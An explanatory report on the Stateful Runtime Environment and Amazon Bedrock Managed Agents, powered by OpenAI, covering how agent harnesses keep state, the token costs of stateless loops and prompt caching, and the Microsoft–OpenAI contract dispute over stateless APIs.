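# The Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents on Amazon Bedrock

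## What AWS and OpenAI announced and what customers can use

In February 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced the Stateful Runtime Environment, a system for running AI agents. It is designed to let an agent keep its history, tool results, work in progress and permissions from one step of a task to the next. The work reached customers as Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Bedrock Managed Agents for short). In December 2026 the product is in public preview, according to OpenAI's (2026) 1 December post for re:Invent, the AWS conference. Customers in general can use a public preview, but its features and terms may still change, and AWS has not yet declared the service generally available.

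### Agents, harnesses and the AWS services around them

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that gives companies access to AI models. It offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon, with one set of access controls and one bill. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. If a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken, a model can draft a reply, but it can't look up the order or issue a refund until a developer gives it tools. Tools are functions in other software that the model can call, such as a search of the order database or a refund request to the payment system.

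An agent is a model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. In the kettle case, the model retrieves the order record, which shows that the kettle cost $60. It then retrieves the refund policy, which requires a manager's approval for anything above $50, so it sends the manager a request. The manager approves it the next morning, and the agent issues the refund and writes to the customer. In each round, the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result returns to the model. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop.

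The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop. It passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, manages the growing history and handles the error if the order database doesn't respond. Gallitelli, an engineer who compared AWS's ways of running agents at the end of April 2026, found that they differ mainly in who supplies the harness. OpenAI built one for its coding agent, Codex, and the Codex harness is also at the core of Bedrock Managed Agents, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, that when Codex does something impressive, it isn't always clear whether the model or the harness is responsible.

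The harness and the tools also need computers to run on, a place to store memories, and a way to prove to other systems who is making a request. AWS sells these components under the name AgentCore. In the same interview, Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, described them as primitives that a customer can configure and combine. They work with any model. In AgentCore Runtime, the hosting component, AWS provides isolation between sessions, scaling and access checks, while the customer writes the agent itself. The AWS documentation tells customers, "The orchestration loop is yours." In Bedrock Managed Agents, AgentCore still provides the default computing environment, but OpenAI supplies a ready-made loop, and the customer instead specifies what the agent should do and what it may access.

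### The promise of 27 February

OpenAI and Amazon first announced the Stateful Runtime Environment as part of a much larger deal, in which Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. They said they would build the environment together, run it on OpenAI's models, and offer it through Bedrock (OpenAI, 2026). It would let developers keep context, remember prior work, work across software tools and data sources, and use computing power. The companies also promised to integrate it with AgentCore so that agents would run alongside whatever else a customer had on AWS.

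Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, explained the motive in a television interview that Amazon quoted the same day, saying that developers "don't want to start from scratch every time" they use a model. They start from scratch by default because the ordinary way to use a model through an API is a stateless call, in which the model answers only from what the request contains. When the manager approves the kettle refund on Tuesday morning, a model called this way doesn't have Monday's order lookup unless the shop's own software sends it again.

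A second post that day described the remedy in more detail. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promised agents a "working context" that carries forward from step to step, and listed what would be in it:

- Memory and history: in the kettle case, what the customer wrote and what the agent has already replied.
- Tool and workflow state, such as the order record the agent fetched and the fact that the refund is waiting for a manager.
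- "Environment use", which OpenAI left undefined. The natural reading is the agent's use of its computing space, for instance a half-finished spreadsheet of damaged deliveries.
- Identity and permission boundaries. An agent that could refund up to $50 by itself on Monday should have exactly the same limit when it picks the task up on Tuesday.

The last item matters because a company that lets software issue refunds cares at least as much about what the software is allowed to do after a pause as about what it remembers. The same concern applies to OpenAI's examples, which are customer support across several systems, sales operations, internal IT automation, and finance processes with approvals and audits. All of these involve waiting, and several require a person's approval.

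OpenAI also said the runtime would operate inside the customer's AWS environment and work with the security rules and tools already there. For a bank or hospital that keeps its records on AWS, this may matter more than any feature of the agent, because a security team has already reviewed that environment.

The February posts did not specify prices, regions, model versions or a programming interface. The joint announcement put the launch "in the next few months", while OpenAI's own post said "available soon" and invited interested customers to get in touch. The companies also wrote that these environments "will be trained to run optimally" on AWS infrastructure, which is puzzling because training normally applies to models, not environments. Based on Altman's remarks in April, they may have meant that OpenAI adapts the model and harness to each other, partly in the later stages of the model's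 training and partly through the instructions it receives. Neither company has said whether this is what the phrase meant.

The same announcement introduced AWS customers to OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of agents that is separate from the Stateful Runtime Environment. AWS became the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute it. Both companies also call OpenAI's most capable models "frontier models", so "OpenAI frontier" in an AWS text usually refers to those models, not the platform.

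### From limited preview to public preview

Two months later, on 28 April, OpenAI (2026) and AWS released OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Codex on Bedrock, and Bedrock Managed Agents in limited preview, which is open only to admitted customers. Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights had been an obstacle, and Microsoft and OpenAI had published their amended agreement only the day before.

AWS's launch notice, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), gave more concrete details than anything from February. Every agent would have its own identity, log each action, and run in the customer's environment, with all inference (the computation that produces the model's answers) on Bedrock. Altman and Garman explained some of the reasoning in the Stratechery interview. Garman said customers had until then had to connect models to their own data, applications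 and tools themselves. Customers with a problem would call AWS first, and AWS would bring in OpenAI when it needed help with a bug.

Two of the three offerings, the models and Codex, became generally available in June. Bedrock Managed Agents did not, as Vaughan (2026) noted at the time in *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA*, and stayed in limited preview.

Bedrock Managed Agents came up again on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's yearly event for developers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) counts more than 20 major announcements from the day. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the keynote, lists the product among them as something OpenAI was launching with AWS, although it was already five months old. Access probably widened at DevDay, but this is an inference from how the service was described before and after. It was in limited preview in early June, AWS labelled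 it "Preview" in November, and OpenAI called it a public preview on 1 December.

In its December post, OpenAI calls the product "Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI", while AWS uses "powered by OpenAI" instead of "for OpenAI". Both names appear to refer to the same product.

AWS invites customers to "quickly deploy production-ready agents" on a service that is still in preview, and the preview label deserves more weight than the sales language. In April, a day after the launch, Gallitelli advised architects to plan for Bedrock Managed Agents but not to rely on it for a production system, because the interface, tool support and prices were still unsettled. Much has become public since then, but the part of the advice based on the release stage still holds in December.

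### Is Bedrock Managed Agents the Stateful Runtime Environment?

The Stateful Runtime Environment announced in February almost certainly became the product launched on 28 April, but the evidence is circumstantial. The February name does not appear in the launch texts that OpenAI, AWS and Amazon published that day, or on the AWS product page. Neither company has explicitly said that the environment became the product.

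The most direct evidence linking the Stateful Runtime Environment to Bedrock Managed Agents is a passing remark by Altman in a Stratechery interview about Bedrock Managed Agents. He said customers shouldn't have to care which chips their work runs on, for example "when you go build a new kind of agent in the SRE". The newsletter's editor expanded the initials in brackets as Stateful Runtime Environment. Altman used the abbreviation as if it were a familiar internal name for the product. One remark in a long conversation is a weak basis for a contract, but it came from the head of one of the two companies that built the product.

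Gallitelli's comparison, based on the programming interfaces as of 29 April, instead lists the Stateful Runtime Environment as still to come. Gallitelli calls it the real architectural shift because each agent session was then ephemeral and lost its state at the end. But this is inconsistent with the comparison's decision chart, which directs readers who want the "OpenAI-optimized Stateful Runtime Environment" to Bedrock Managed Agents. The comparison also marks the memory of Bedrock Managed Agents as "TBD", so the remark about ephemeral sessions can't have come from testing that product. Its launch estimate, "in the next few months", repeats the wording of the February announcement, which was by then two months old.

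AWS's later descriptions weaken the objection further. In its April launch text, Amazon (2026) listed memory that persists across sessions among the needs the product was meant to address. By June, AWS's *OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock* was advertising "persistent memory" as part of Bedrock Managed Agents. The product also closely resembles what the companies announced in February, which was a jointly developed system on Bedrock that would use OpenAI's models, tie into AgentCore, keep context, and give agents an identity and computing power. The jointly developed product they shipped on Bedrock uses OpenAI's models, preserves context, gives each agent its own AWS identity, and takes its default computing environment from AgentCore. This is consistent with Garman's account that the two teams built the product together from AgentCore components and OpenAI's models.

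The Stateful Runtime Environment could instead be an underlying layer, with Bedrock Managed Agents as the first of several products built on it. Nothing public rules this out. The distinction makes little difference to someone deciding what to build on in December 2026, because Bedrock Managed Agents is the product that matches the February description. It would matter to someone who used the February posts as documentation for Bedrock Managed Agents. Those posts describe what the companies intended to build, so each part of the promised working context needs checking against the current service.

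### Three offerings that are easy to mix up

AWS and OpenAI announced three things together in April, and people have been confusing them since. Stratechery's introduction to the interview suggests thinking of Bedrock Managed Agents as "Codex in AWS". That describes the idea well, but the phrase is easy to confuse with Codex on Amazon Bedrock, which is a different offering.

| Offering | What the customer gets | Who runs the agent loop | Release stage |
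|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Answers from an OpenAI model, through Bedrock's interfaces | The customer's own software, if there is an agent at all | Limited preview in April 2026, generally available since June |
| Codex on Bedrock | OpenAI's coding agent, with Bedrock supplying the model's answers | Codex, on the developer's machine | Limited preview in April 2026, generally available since June |
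| Bedrock Managed Agents | A service for building and running the customer's own agents | The Codex harness, which AWS runs as a service | Limited preview in April 2026, public preview in December |

The kettle shop could use all three. Its programmers might write the refund page with Codex on Bedrock. The page could call an OpenAI model on Bedrock to sort incoming complaints into categories, handling each request without any memory of earlier ones. Bedrock Managed Agents is designed for jobs like the refund agent's, which has to wait overnight for a manager and then continue. Vaughan distinguishes the two Codex-related offerings by where the agent loop runs. Codex works locally and sends only its model requests to Bedrock, while Bedrock Managed Agents runs the entire loop as a service. In June, OpenAI's own cloud agents were not available through Codex on Bedrock, so buying Codex this way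 did not give customers a hosted agent.

The mix-up also confuses the dates. The limited preview began in April 2026. By Amazon's running record, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 followed in June and the three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July. In September only one model was added, GPT-6 Astra, which became generally available on Bedrock on the 8th, but some coverage that month gave the impression that OpenAI's models had only just reached AWS.

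OpenAI said in December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, in less than six months there. OpenAI's statement did not include the number of customers or agents on Bedrock Managed Agents, and model growth can't be used to estimate either, because a company can send millions of requests to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock without using the agent service.

### Models and regions

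New OpenAI models have kept arriving on Bedrock since September. AWS led its 2 November weekly roundup with GPT-6.1 Terra, and the December announcement added GPT-6 Cyber, a security model for eligible customers. It is less clear which of these models Bedrock Managed Agents supports. At the launch, Gallitelli listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the two models that AWS had named for the Bedrock preview. The later product page mentions only "OpenAI models", without versions. A model's presence in the Bedrock catalogue does not establish that Bedrock Managed Agents supports it, because the model must also work with the harness, and AWS has not said that every new model does so as soon as it arrives on Bedrock.

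It is also unclear which AWS regions, the separate geographic areas where AWS runs its data centres, offer Bedrock Managed Agents. Vaughan reported in June that GPT-5.5 was available only from Ohio and GPT-5.4 only from Ohio and Oregon, and warned that this might not satisfy companies that must keep data in Europe or Asia. Those limits applied to the models and Codex, and they are half a year old. The product page for Bedrock Managed Agents uses the phrase "globally available AWS infrastructure", which describes AWS's data centres in general and doesn't commit the service to any particular region. A team with a legal duty to keep its data in one country should confirm the region and model version with AWS before designing anything around the preview.

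## What stateless calls leave the developer to build

A developer can build an agent on AWS without Bedrock Managed Agents, using a program that calls OpenAI's models on Bedrock in a loop. The developer then has to write or assemble whatever the harness and runtime would have supplied. This takes a modest amount of code for a job involving one kettle and one refund, but much more for a longer job.

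### Forty steps on stateless calls

Suppose a delivery company drops a pallet, and twelve of the kettle shop's customers write in about broken $60 kettles. The agent looks up the twelve orders one at a time, reads the refund policy, lists the damage in a spreadsheet and asks the manager to approve the refunds. That takes 15 steps. The manager answers the next morning. The agent then issues twelve refunds and sends twelve emails, and the model's 40th response is a short report for the staff. This is an ordinary length for an agent's task. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, describe sessions of 30 to 50 or more tool calls as routine for research and coding agents.

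In its guide to conversation state, OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". The shop's application therefore has to assemble everything the model needs to know for each of its forty requests. The first request contains the instructions, the tool definitions and the customers' complaints. Bolin (2026) shows in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how the prompt then grows in Codex. After each tool call, the application appends the call and its result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. By step 13, the prompt contains all twelve order records.

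The application also has to save the encrypted reasoning items that OpenAI's reasoning models return along with their tool requests. OpenAI advises developers to send back every item. If the shop's application stores only the readable messages, the model has to continue without its earlier reasoning.

Stateless APIs also leave developers with harder work than resending the history. When OpenAI announced the Stateful Runtime Environment in February, it said that development teams using these APIs have to work out how to run tools, handle errors and resume long tasks safely. At step 20, for example, the payment service might time out during the fifth refund, and the model can't tell from an error message whether the money went out. If the application tries again, the customer could be refunded twice and receive $120. A common solution is to give each refund a unique reference, record it before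 sending the request, and have the payment service ignore any second request with the same reference.

The overnight wait causes different problems. If the server restarts at 2 a.m., the application must reload the history in the morning, find the manager's answer, check that it covers these twelve refunds, obtain fresh credentials and continue from step 16. It should also look up the orders again, because the saved records date from Monday and a customer may have phoned that evening and received a refund.

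The refund job has several kinds of state, and they belong in different places:

| Kind of state | In the refund job | Where a developer might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Complaints, tool requests and reasoning items | A database, from which the application resends it |
| Tool results | Twelve order records | The history, or file storage if they are large |
| Files | The damage spreadsheet | A disk or storage service that outlasts the running program |
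| Progress | Four refunds confirmed, a fifth uncertain | A database table, updated before and after each action |
| Approvals | The manager's answer and the amounts it covers | A workflow system or database |
| Identity and permissions | Access to orders, and the $50 limit on refunds without approval | An IAM role (an AWS identity with a list of permitted actions) and checks in the refund tool |
| Memory across jobs | This delivery company often damages kettles | A separate store that the application searches when a new job starts |

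The refund tool needs to enforce the $50 limit even if the instructions also mention it, because instructions only influence what the model requests, and the tool determines what happens. Similarly, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

AWS sells services that store some of this state. Its Bedrock session APIs store history and state for applications built with open-source frameworks such as LangGraph, according to AWS. Agents hosted on AgentCore Runtime previously lost the files they had written when their sessions stopped, as described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (March 2026). Managed session storage, released as a preview, keeps whatever the agent writes to a chosen directory.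 These services reduce the work, but the developer still has to connect them and decide how to handle a half-finished refund.

### How the input adds up

Models read text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Call the fixed instructions and tool definitions S tokens, and suppose each step adds d tokens, made up of the model's tool request and the tool's result. The first request contains S tokens, the second S + d, and the third S + 2d. Request number k contains S + (k − 1)d. Adding up all n requests gives:

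total input = nS + dn(n − 1)/2

With S = 4,000, d = 1,500 and n = 40, the instructions account for 40 × 4,000 = 160,000 tokens and the growing history for 1,500 × 780 = 1,170,000. In total, the model processes 1,330,000 input tokens, about 21 times the 62,500 in the last request.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job of 80 steps needs about 5.1 million input tokens, nearly four times as many as a job of 40. A long job can therefore become expensive well before it fills the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one request. OpenAI gives this limit as 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. At 1,500 tokens a step, the refund agent would reach it after roughly 700 steps, having sent nearly 370 million tokens in total.

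The number of rounds matters as much as the amount of text. If one model response contains all twelve order lookups, the application can run them together and return all twelve results in the next request. Batching the refunds and emails in the same way reduces the job from 40 requests to seven. The final prompt is still 62,500 tokens, but the total input falls to 208,000. The shop might still prefer to issue the refunds one by one so that it can stop after the first mistake.

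### What a stateful service changes

The model keeps no memory of the job between calls, whether the service is stateless or stateful. In a stateful service, the runtime stores the history and supplies it to the model again, so the developer's program no longer has to.

Codex is good evidence for this, because Bedrock Managed Agents uses the same harness. In January 2026, Codex could already work through long coding tasks, and Bolin reported that it did so with fully stateless requests. The harness kept the history on the user's machine and resent it with each request. OpenAI had a feature for storing earlier responses on its servers but left it out of Codex, mainly to keep the requests stateless and to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to retain their data.

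OpenAI lets a developer send only the newest message and refer to the earlier ones by an identifier, but it still charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. In the refund job, the shop's program would send far less text, but the model would still receive 1,330,000 tokens of input.

Two techniques reduce the cost, and both work with or without a stateful service. The first is compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version. If the application compacts the first 20 steps from 30,000 tokens to 3,000, the job needs about 824,000 input tokens, including the compaction request, instead of 1,330,000.

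The other technique is prompt caching. The provider saves the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins in exactly the same way. This is the closest thing to memory on the model's side, but it is temporary and does not change how the model generates its answer. Caching works well for an agent's history because each prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt followed by new material.

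For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write tokens to the cache for at least 30 minutes. Reading them back costs a tenth of the normal rate on most of these models and a twentieth on four of the newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra. In the refund job, the application would write each of the 62,500 distinct tokens once and read the other 1,267,500 from the cache. The bill can be expressed as an equivalent number of tokens at the normal rate:

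62,500 × 1.25 + 1,267,500 × 0.1 = 204,875

That is 85% less than without caching, if no step misses the cache. The manager's overnight delay causes one miss, because the cache expires after 30 minutes by default. The application then has to write 26,500 tokens to the cache again, which raises the total to about 234,000. Bedrock's rates for GPT-5.6 are the same, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an AWS article.

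Measurements on real agents are in the same range. Lumer and colleagues had agents answer research questions by searching the web, with 40 sessions for each model and caching method. Caching reduced the cost of GPT-5.2 by 79% to 81%, but that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 28% to 41%. These savings are relative to sessions in which they deliberately defeated the cache by putting a random identifier at the start of the prompt. A developer who puts the current time at the top of the instructions defeats the cache in the same way by accident.

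They found that caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching everything, but their instructions were 10,000 tokens long and made up much of the input. This finding doesn't carry over to the refund job, where the history is far longer than the instructions and caching only the instructions would save about a tenth.

Small changes can also cause expensive cache misses. The early Codex code for connecting outside tools sometimes listed them in a different order between requests, which broke the match. Changing the model or the set of tools halfway through a job has the same effect. Compaction also breaks the match from the point where the text changes. OpenAI warns that keeping a session open in its own Agents API does not guarantee a cache hit, so a team should check the cached-token counts in its usage data before assuming that a stateful service will be cheaper. Cached tokens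 still count towards OpenAI's tokens-per-minute limits.

### The Responses API as a middle case

OpenAI's Responses API falls between plain stateless calls and a managed agent. Developers can use it statelessly, as Codex did in January, or have it store the conversation. By default, OpenAI saves each response for 30 days. To continue a conversation, the developer passes the last response's identifier as `previous_response_id`, and the service rebuilds the history from there. OpenAI also offers a Conversations API, which stores messages, tool calls and tool results without the 30-day limit.

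This handles the first row in the table of state and the tool results that are part of the history. The rest is still the developer's job. When the model requests a refund, the shop's application has to run the refund tool, deal with the timeout and send back the result. The API has no record of whether the payment service paid. It doesn't wait for the manager, wake the application in the morning or keep the spreadsheet on the shop's server. OpenAI can run some tools itself, such as web search, but not a function that exists only in the shop's software.

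OpenAI has since made the stored version faster. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, describe a connection that stays open between steps. While it is open, the server keeps the recent history in memory and the application sends only what is new. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* guide reports that tasks with 20 or more tool calls have finished up to about 40% faster. Codex moved most of its traffic to this method. The method saves time but doesn't reduce the context the model needs, and the application still runs its own tools.

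Bedrock supports only part of this. AWS first added the Responses API in December 2025, and its *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI* (2025) said developers would no longer have to manage history by hand. "Stateless" was also a contractual term at the time, because Microsoft's cloud had exclusive rights to OpenAI's stateless API, as VentureBeat reported in February. AWS runs its own version of the API, and its features and behaviour may differ from the original, according to OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*.

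Developers can choose between two Bedrock endpoints, or addresses. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommends `bedrock-runtime` for most new applications and `bedrock-mantle` for features that `bedrock-runtime` lacks.

| Feature | OpenAI's own API | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a stored response | Yes | Yes, on both endpoints |
| Default storage of responses | 30 days | 30 days |
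| Prompt caching | Yes | Yes, depending on the model |
| Calling the developer's own functions | Yes | Yes |
| Background requests, which continue without an open connection | Yes | `bedrock-mantle` only |
| Web search run by the provider | Yes | `bedrock-mantle` only |
| WebSocket connections | Yes | No |
| Shell tool and provider-run file search | Yes | No |

Support for the Conversations API is less certain. AWS's *Responses API* page lists `bedrock-runtime` operations for creating, retrieving, cancelling and deleting a response, but none for a conversation object or for OpenAI's separate compaction request. A developer moving an application from OpenAI's API to Bedrock should assume that both are missing until a test shows otherwise.

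On `bedrock-runtime`, each stored response belongs to the AWS region that processed it. A request that uses global routing can be processed and stored in any commercial region the routing covers, so AWS advises customers with data residency requirements to choose routing within one geographic area. They can also switch storage off, but then they can't continue from an earlier response and have to resend the history themselves.

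AWS's *APIs supported by Amazon Bedrock* labels the Chat Completions API "stateless" and the Responses API "stateful". Those labels are fair for conversation history, but they can mislead someone choosing how to run an agent. A conversation that is stateful in this sense would not have stopped the shop from paying the same customer twice.

### Does the task need a stateful runtime?

Many tasks don't need state carried from one call to the next. OpenAI's February post described the simple cases that prototypes handle as "one prompt, one answer, maybe one tool call", and plenty of useful production work fits that description. Sorting complaints into categories, for example, takes one request per complaint. If a request fails, the application can safely send it again. The instructions are the same every time, so caching still helps. OpenAI describes an application that grades finished conversations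 one at a time and gets about 70% of its input tokens from the cache.

Even a task that waits for a person can run without an agent that keeps its state. In the original kettle case, the developer knows the steps in advance, so ordinary code can carry them out. The code marks the refund as "waiting" in a database until the manager approves it, and calls a model only once, to write the email. This is cheaper and easier to test than an agent. Most of the twelve-kettle job could also run this way if every customer just wanted a refund.

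The case for an agent is stronger when the customers want different things. One asks for a replacement, another paid with a gift card, and a third has given an order number that doesn't exist. The model then has to choose the next step from what it has just found, and the developer can't write out every path beforehand. These questions help to separate the cases:

1. Does the model have to decide the steps as it goes? If not, use ordinary code with single calls where they help.
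2. If the program stopped halfway, could it safely start again from the beginning? If it could, and the job takes only a few minutes, a simple loop is enough. The Responses API can store the history.
3. Does the job have to wait for hours, keep files, or continue under the same permissions after an approval? Each of these adds state that the Responses API doesn't manage.
4. Could repeating or losing a step cost money or change someone's records? Then progress needs to be stored outside the conversation, whichever service runs the agent.

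A task that needs the model to choose its steps and can't safely restart is a good candidate for a stateful runtime, especially if it also involves many tools or several approvals. Applied to the shop's work, the questions give these answers:

| Task | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Sort a complaint into a category | One stateless call |
| Draft a reply after looking up one order | Two calls, with the lookup in ordinary code or as a tool |
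| Research a supplier on the web for five minutes | A short agent loop, perhaps with the Responses API storing the history |
| Refund one kettle after approval | Ordinary code and a database, with one call for the email |
| Resolve twelve different complaints over two days, with approvals | A stateful runtime, or an equivalent that the shop builds itself |

The last row leaves the developer a choice, because storing state with a provider has a drawback. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that moving to another cloud may become harder, depending on what the runtime stores and how portable it is. A shop that keeps its orders, approvals and refund records in its own database can change the agent service later and lose little more than the conversation. It would need most of those records anyway, since a runtime that resumes correctly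 at step 20 still has to check with the payment service whether the fifth refund went through.

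## How contracts with Microsoft and Amazon shaped the service

In February 2026, Microsoft's Azure had exclusive rights to sell stateless access to OpenAI's models, except for sales by OpenAI itself. OpenAI therefore couldn't put its models on Bedrock for AWS customers to call statelessly. An environment that kept an agent's state appeared to fall outside Microsoft's rights. DeepLearning.AI noted in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* that the distinction between stateful and stateless had a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

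### Microsoft's rights over stateless APIs

Amazon and OpenAI signed a nondisclosure agreement in May 2023, almost three years before they announced a deal. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed the companies' filings, cites OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as one reason for the delay. Until October 2025, OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies, and Microsoft had the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In the renegotiated contract, Microsoft gave up both restrictions, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

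The October agreement still gave Azure exclusive rights to some products. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reportedly considering suing OpenAI after Amazon's $50B deal* quotes the relevant term: "API products developed with third parties will be exclusive to Azure." Non-API products could run on any cloud.

The word "stateless" became prominent on 27 February, the day OpenAI and Amazon announced their partnership. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that "Azure remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs." They defined the exclusive right as covering "stateless APIs that provide access to OpenAI's models and IP", which customers could buy from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI. They added that any stateless API calls to OpenAI models resulting from a collaboration with an outside company, "including Amazon", "would be hosted on Azure".

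In the same statement, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements", and that OpenAI would share revenue from its partnerships with other clouds. Microsoft therefore stood to earn money from the AWS service too. Altman made the same distinction publicly that day, writing that "our stateless API will remain exclusive to Azure", as VentureBeat reported.

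According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026), Amazon allowed its sales and marketing staff to say that the new environment "is powered by" or "integrates with" OpenAI's models, but not that it "enables access to" them. "Powered by OpenAI" later became part of the product's name, possibly because of this rule.

### The dispute of March 2026

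Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) warned on the first day that Amazon and OpenAI would have to structure the service carefully to avoid breaching Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. Most public information about the dispute comes from that report and other outlets' accounts of it, including Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026).

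Microsoft's executives reportedly believed that the plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. According to TechSpot, they argued that nobody could build a working system of this kind without stateless API calls underneath. A Microsoft spokesperson repeated the sentence about Azure's exclusivity to Reuters and called it a legal obligation that OpenAI understood. An unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We will sue them if they breach it."

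OpenAI and Amazon did not comment publicly, so the account of OpenAI's position also comes from unnamed people. According to TechSpot, OpenAI held that Microsoft's rights covered only stateless access, and that it could build new products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as APIs. A person familiar with OpenAI's position also denied that the arrangement gave customers backdoor access to the stateless models, as Particle News relayed.

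Accounts differed on where Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents, would run. In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said Frontier would "continue to be hosted on Azure", which GeekWire took to include Frontier sold through AWS. But Axios corrected its story to say that customers who bought Frontier from Amazon would get the models' answers through Bedrock, and VentureBeat made a similar correction in March. TechSpot described the Stateful Runtime Environment as the system OpenAI was building to run Frontier on Bedrock. If so, a ruling on Frontier would probably have decided the runtime's position too.

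Microsoft's technical argument was largely right, because even in a stateful service the model keeps no information between calls. If the kettle shop's refund agent needs 40 responses from the model, software has to make 40 stateless calls, regardless of who runs that software.

Those calls did not necessarily infringe Microsoft's rights. The October term concerned API products, and the shop would be buying an agent service, not a way to send its own prompts to a model. That favours OpenAI, but developers also reach an agent service through a programming interface. A court might therefore have had to decide what "primarily" an API means. The February statement favours Microsoft more, because it refers to calls instead of products and names Amazon. Taken literally, it would have required Azure to handle all 40 calls, even with the rest of the agent on AWS. That would have removed much of the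 service's appeal for a bank that chose it to keep its data inside AWS. OpenAI could argue that a call hidden inside the runtime is not an "API call" under the contract, since no customer can make it. The joint statement does not define the term.

BTW Media found no public court filing or ruling on the matter, and the companies were already in talks when the Financial Times published its report. Windows Central thought a lawsuit unlikely, partly because regulators in the US, UK and EU were already investigating Microsoft's cloud licensing.

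### The amendment of 27 April

By then, OpenAI had clear commercial reasons to change the contract. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", and that for many of them this was Bedrock (GeekWire, citing CNBC). Stratechery argued that Microsoft also had a reason to agree. Many companies wanted models on the cloud they already used, which helped OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so Azure's exclusivity was reducing the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

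The amended agreement, which Microsoft summarised on 27 April, removed the restriction:

| Subject | Terms in February 2026 | Terms since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless APIs for OpenAI's models | Azure, or OpenAI directly | Any cloud |
| Products OpenAI develops with other companies | APIs only on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
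| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Include revenue from other clouds | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

Microsoft also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. It remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and Azure gets OpenAI's products first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the capabilities they need. Read strictly, the "and" means OpenAI would still have to release a product first on Azure if Azure could support it but Microsoft declined to. The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) paraphrases the exception as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling", which makes more sense.

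It isn't clear how this clause applies to Bedrock Managed Agents, which AWS and OpenAI released in limited preview the next day. Under the published terms, the companies could treat it as an AWS product, or they could rely on the exception because its default computing environment is AWS's own AgentCore. The clause matters more to customers for future models and features, since OpenAI may have to release some of them on Azure before offering them on Bedrock.

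### What was left of the case for a stateful product

The old contract terms still applied when Altman and Garman gave their interview about Bedrock Managed Agents on Friday 24 April. The interviewer remarked that simply making OpenAI's models available on AWS was probably not allowed. Altman agreed that customers had direct API access on Azure, whereas Amazon's offering was a managed service. Over the weekend, Stratechery heard that Microsoft was about to announce something and wondered whether it would be a lawsuit. By the time the interview came out on Tuesday, the distinction between direct access and a managed service had less legal importance.

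Until then, the stateful design had given OpenAI an argument for selling on AWS at all. Afterwards, OpenAI could offer the plain models there too, and they entered limited preview on the same day as the agent service. In February, VentureBeat had suggested Azure for ordinary API calls and the AWS runtime for complex, long-running agents, but a company could soon do both on AWS.

The amendment also made custom agents on AgentCore a stronger alternative to Bedrock Managed Agents. In the interview, Garman said some customers already ran OpenAI-based agents on AgentCore, but their software had to call OpenAI directly because the models weren't on Bedrock. Once the models were available there, a team could write its own agent loop, run it on AgentCore and call the model through Bedrock, all within AWS. The case for using Bedrock Managed Agents now depends on how much of that work it saves and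 how well the Codex harness performs.

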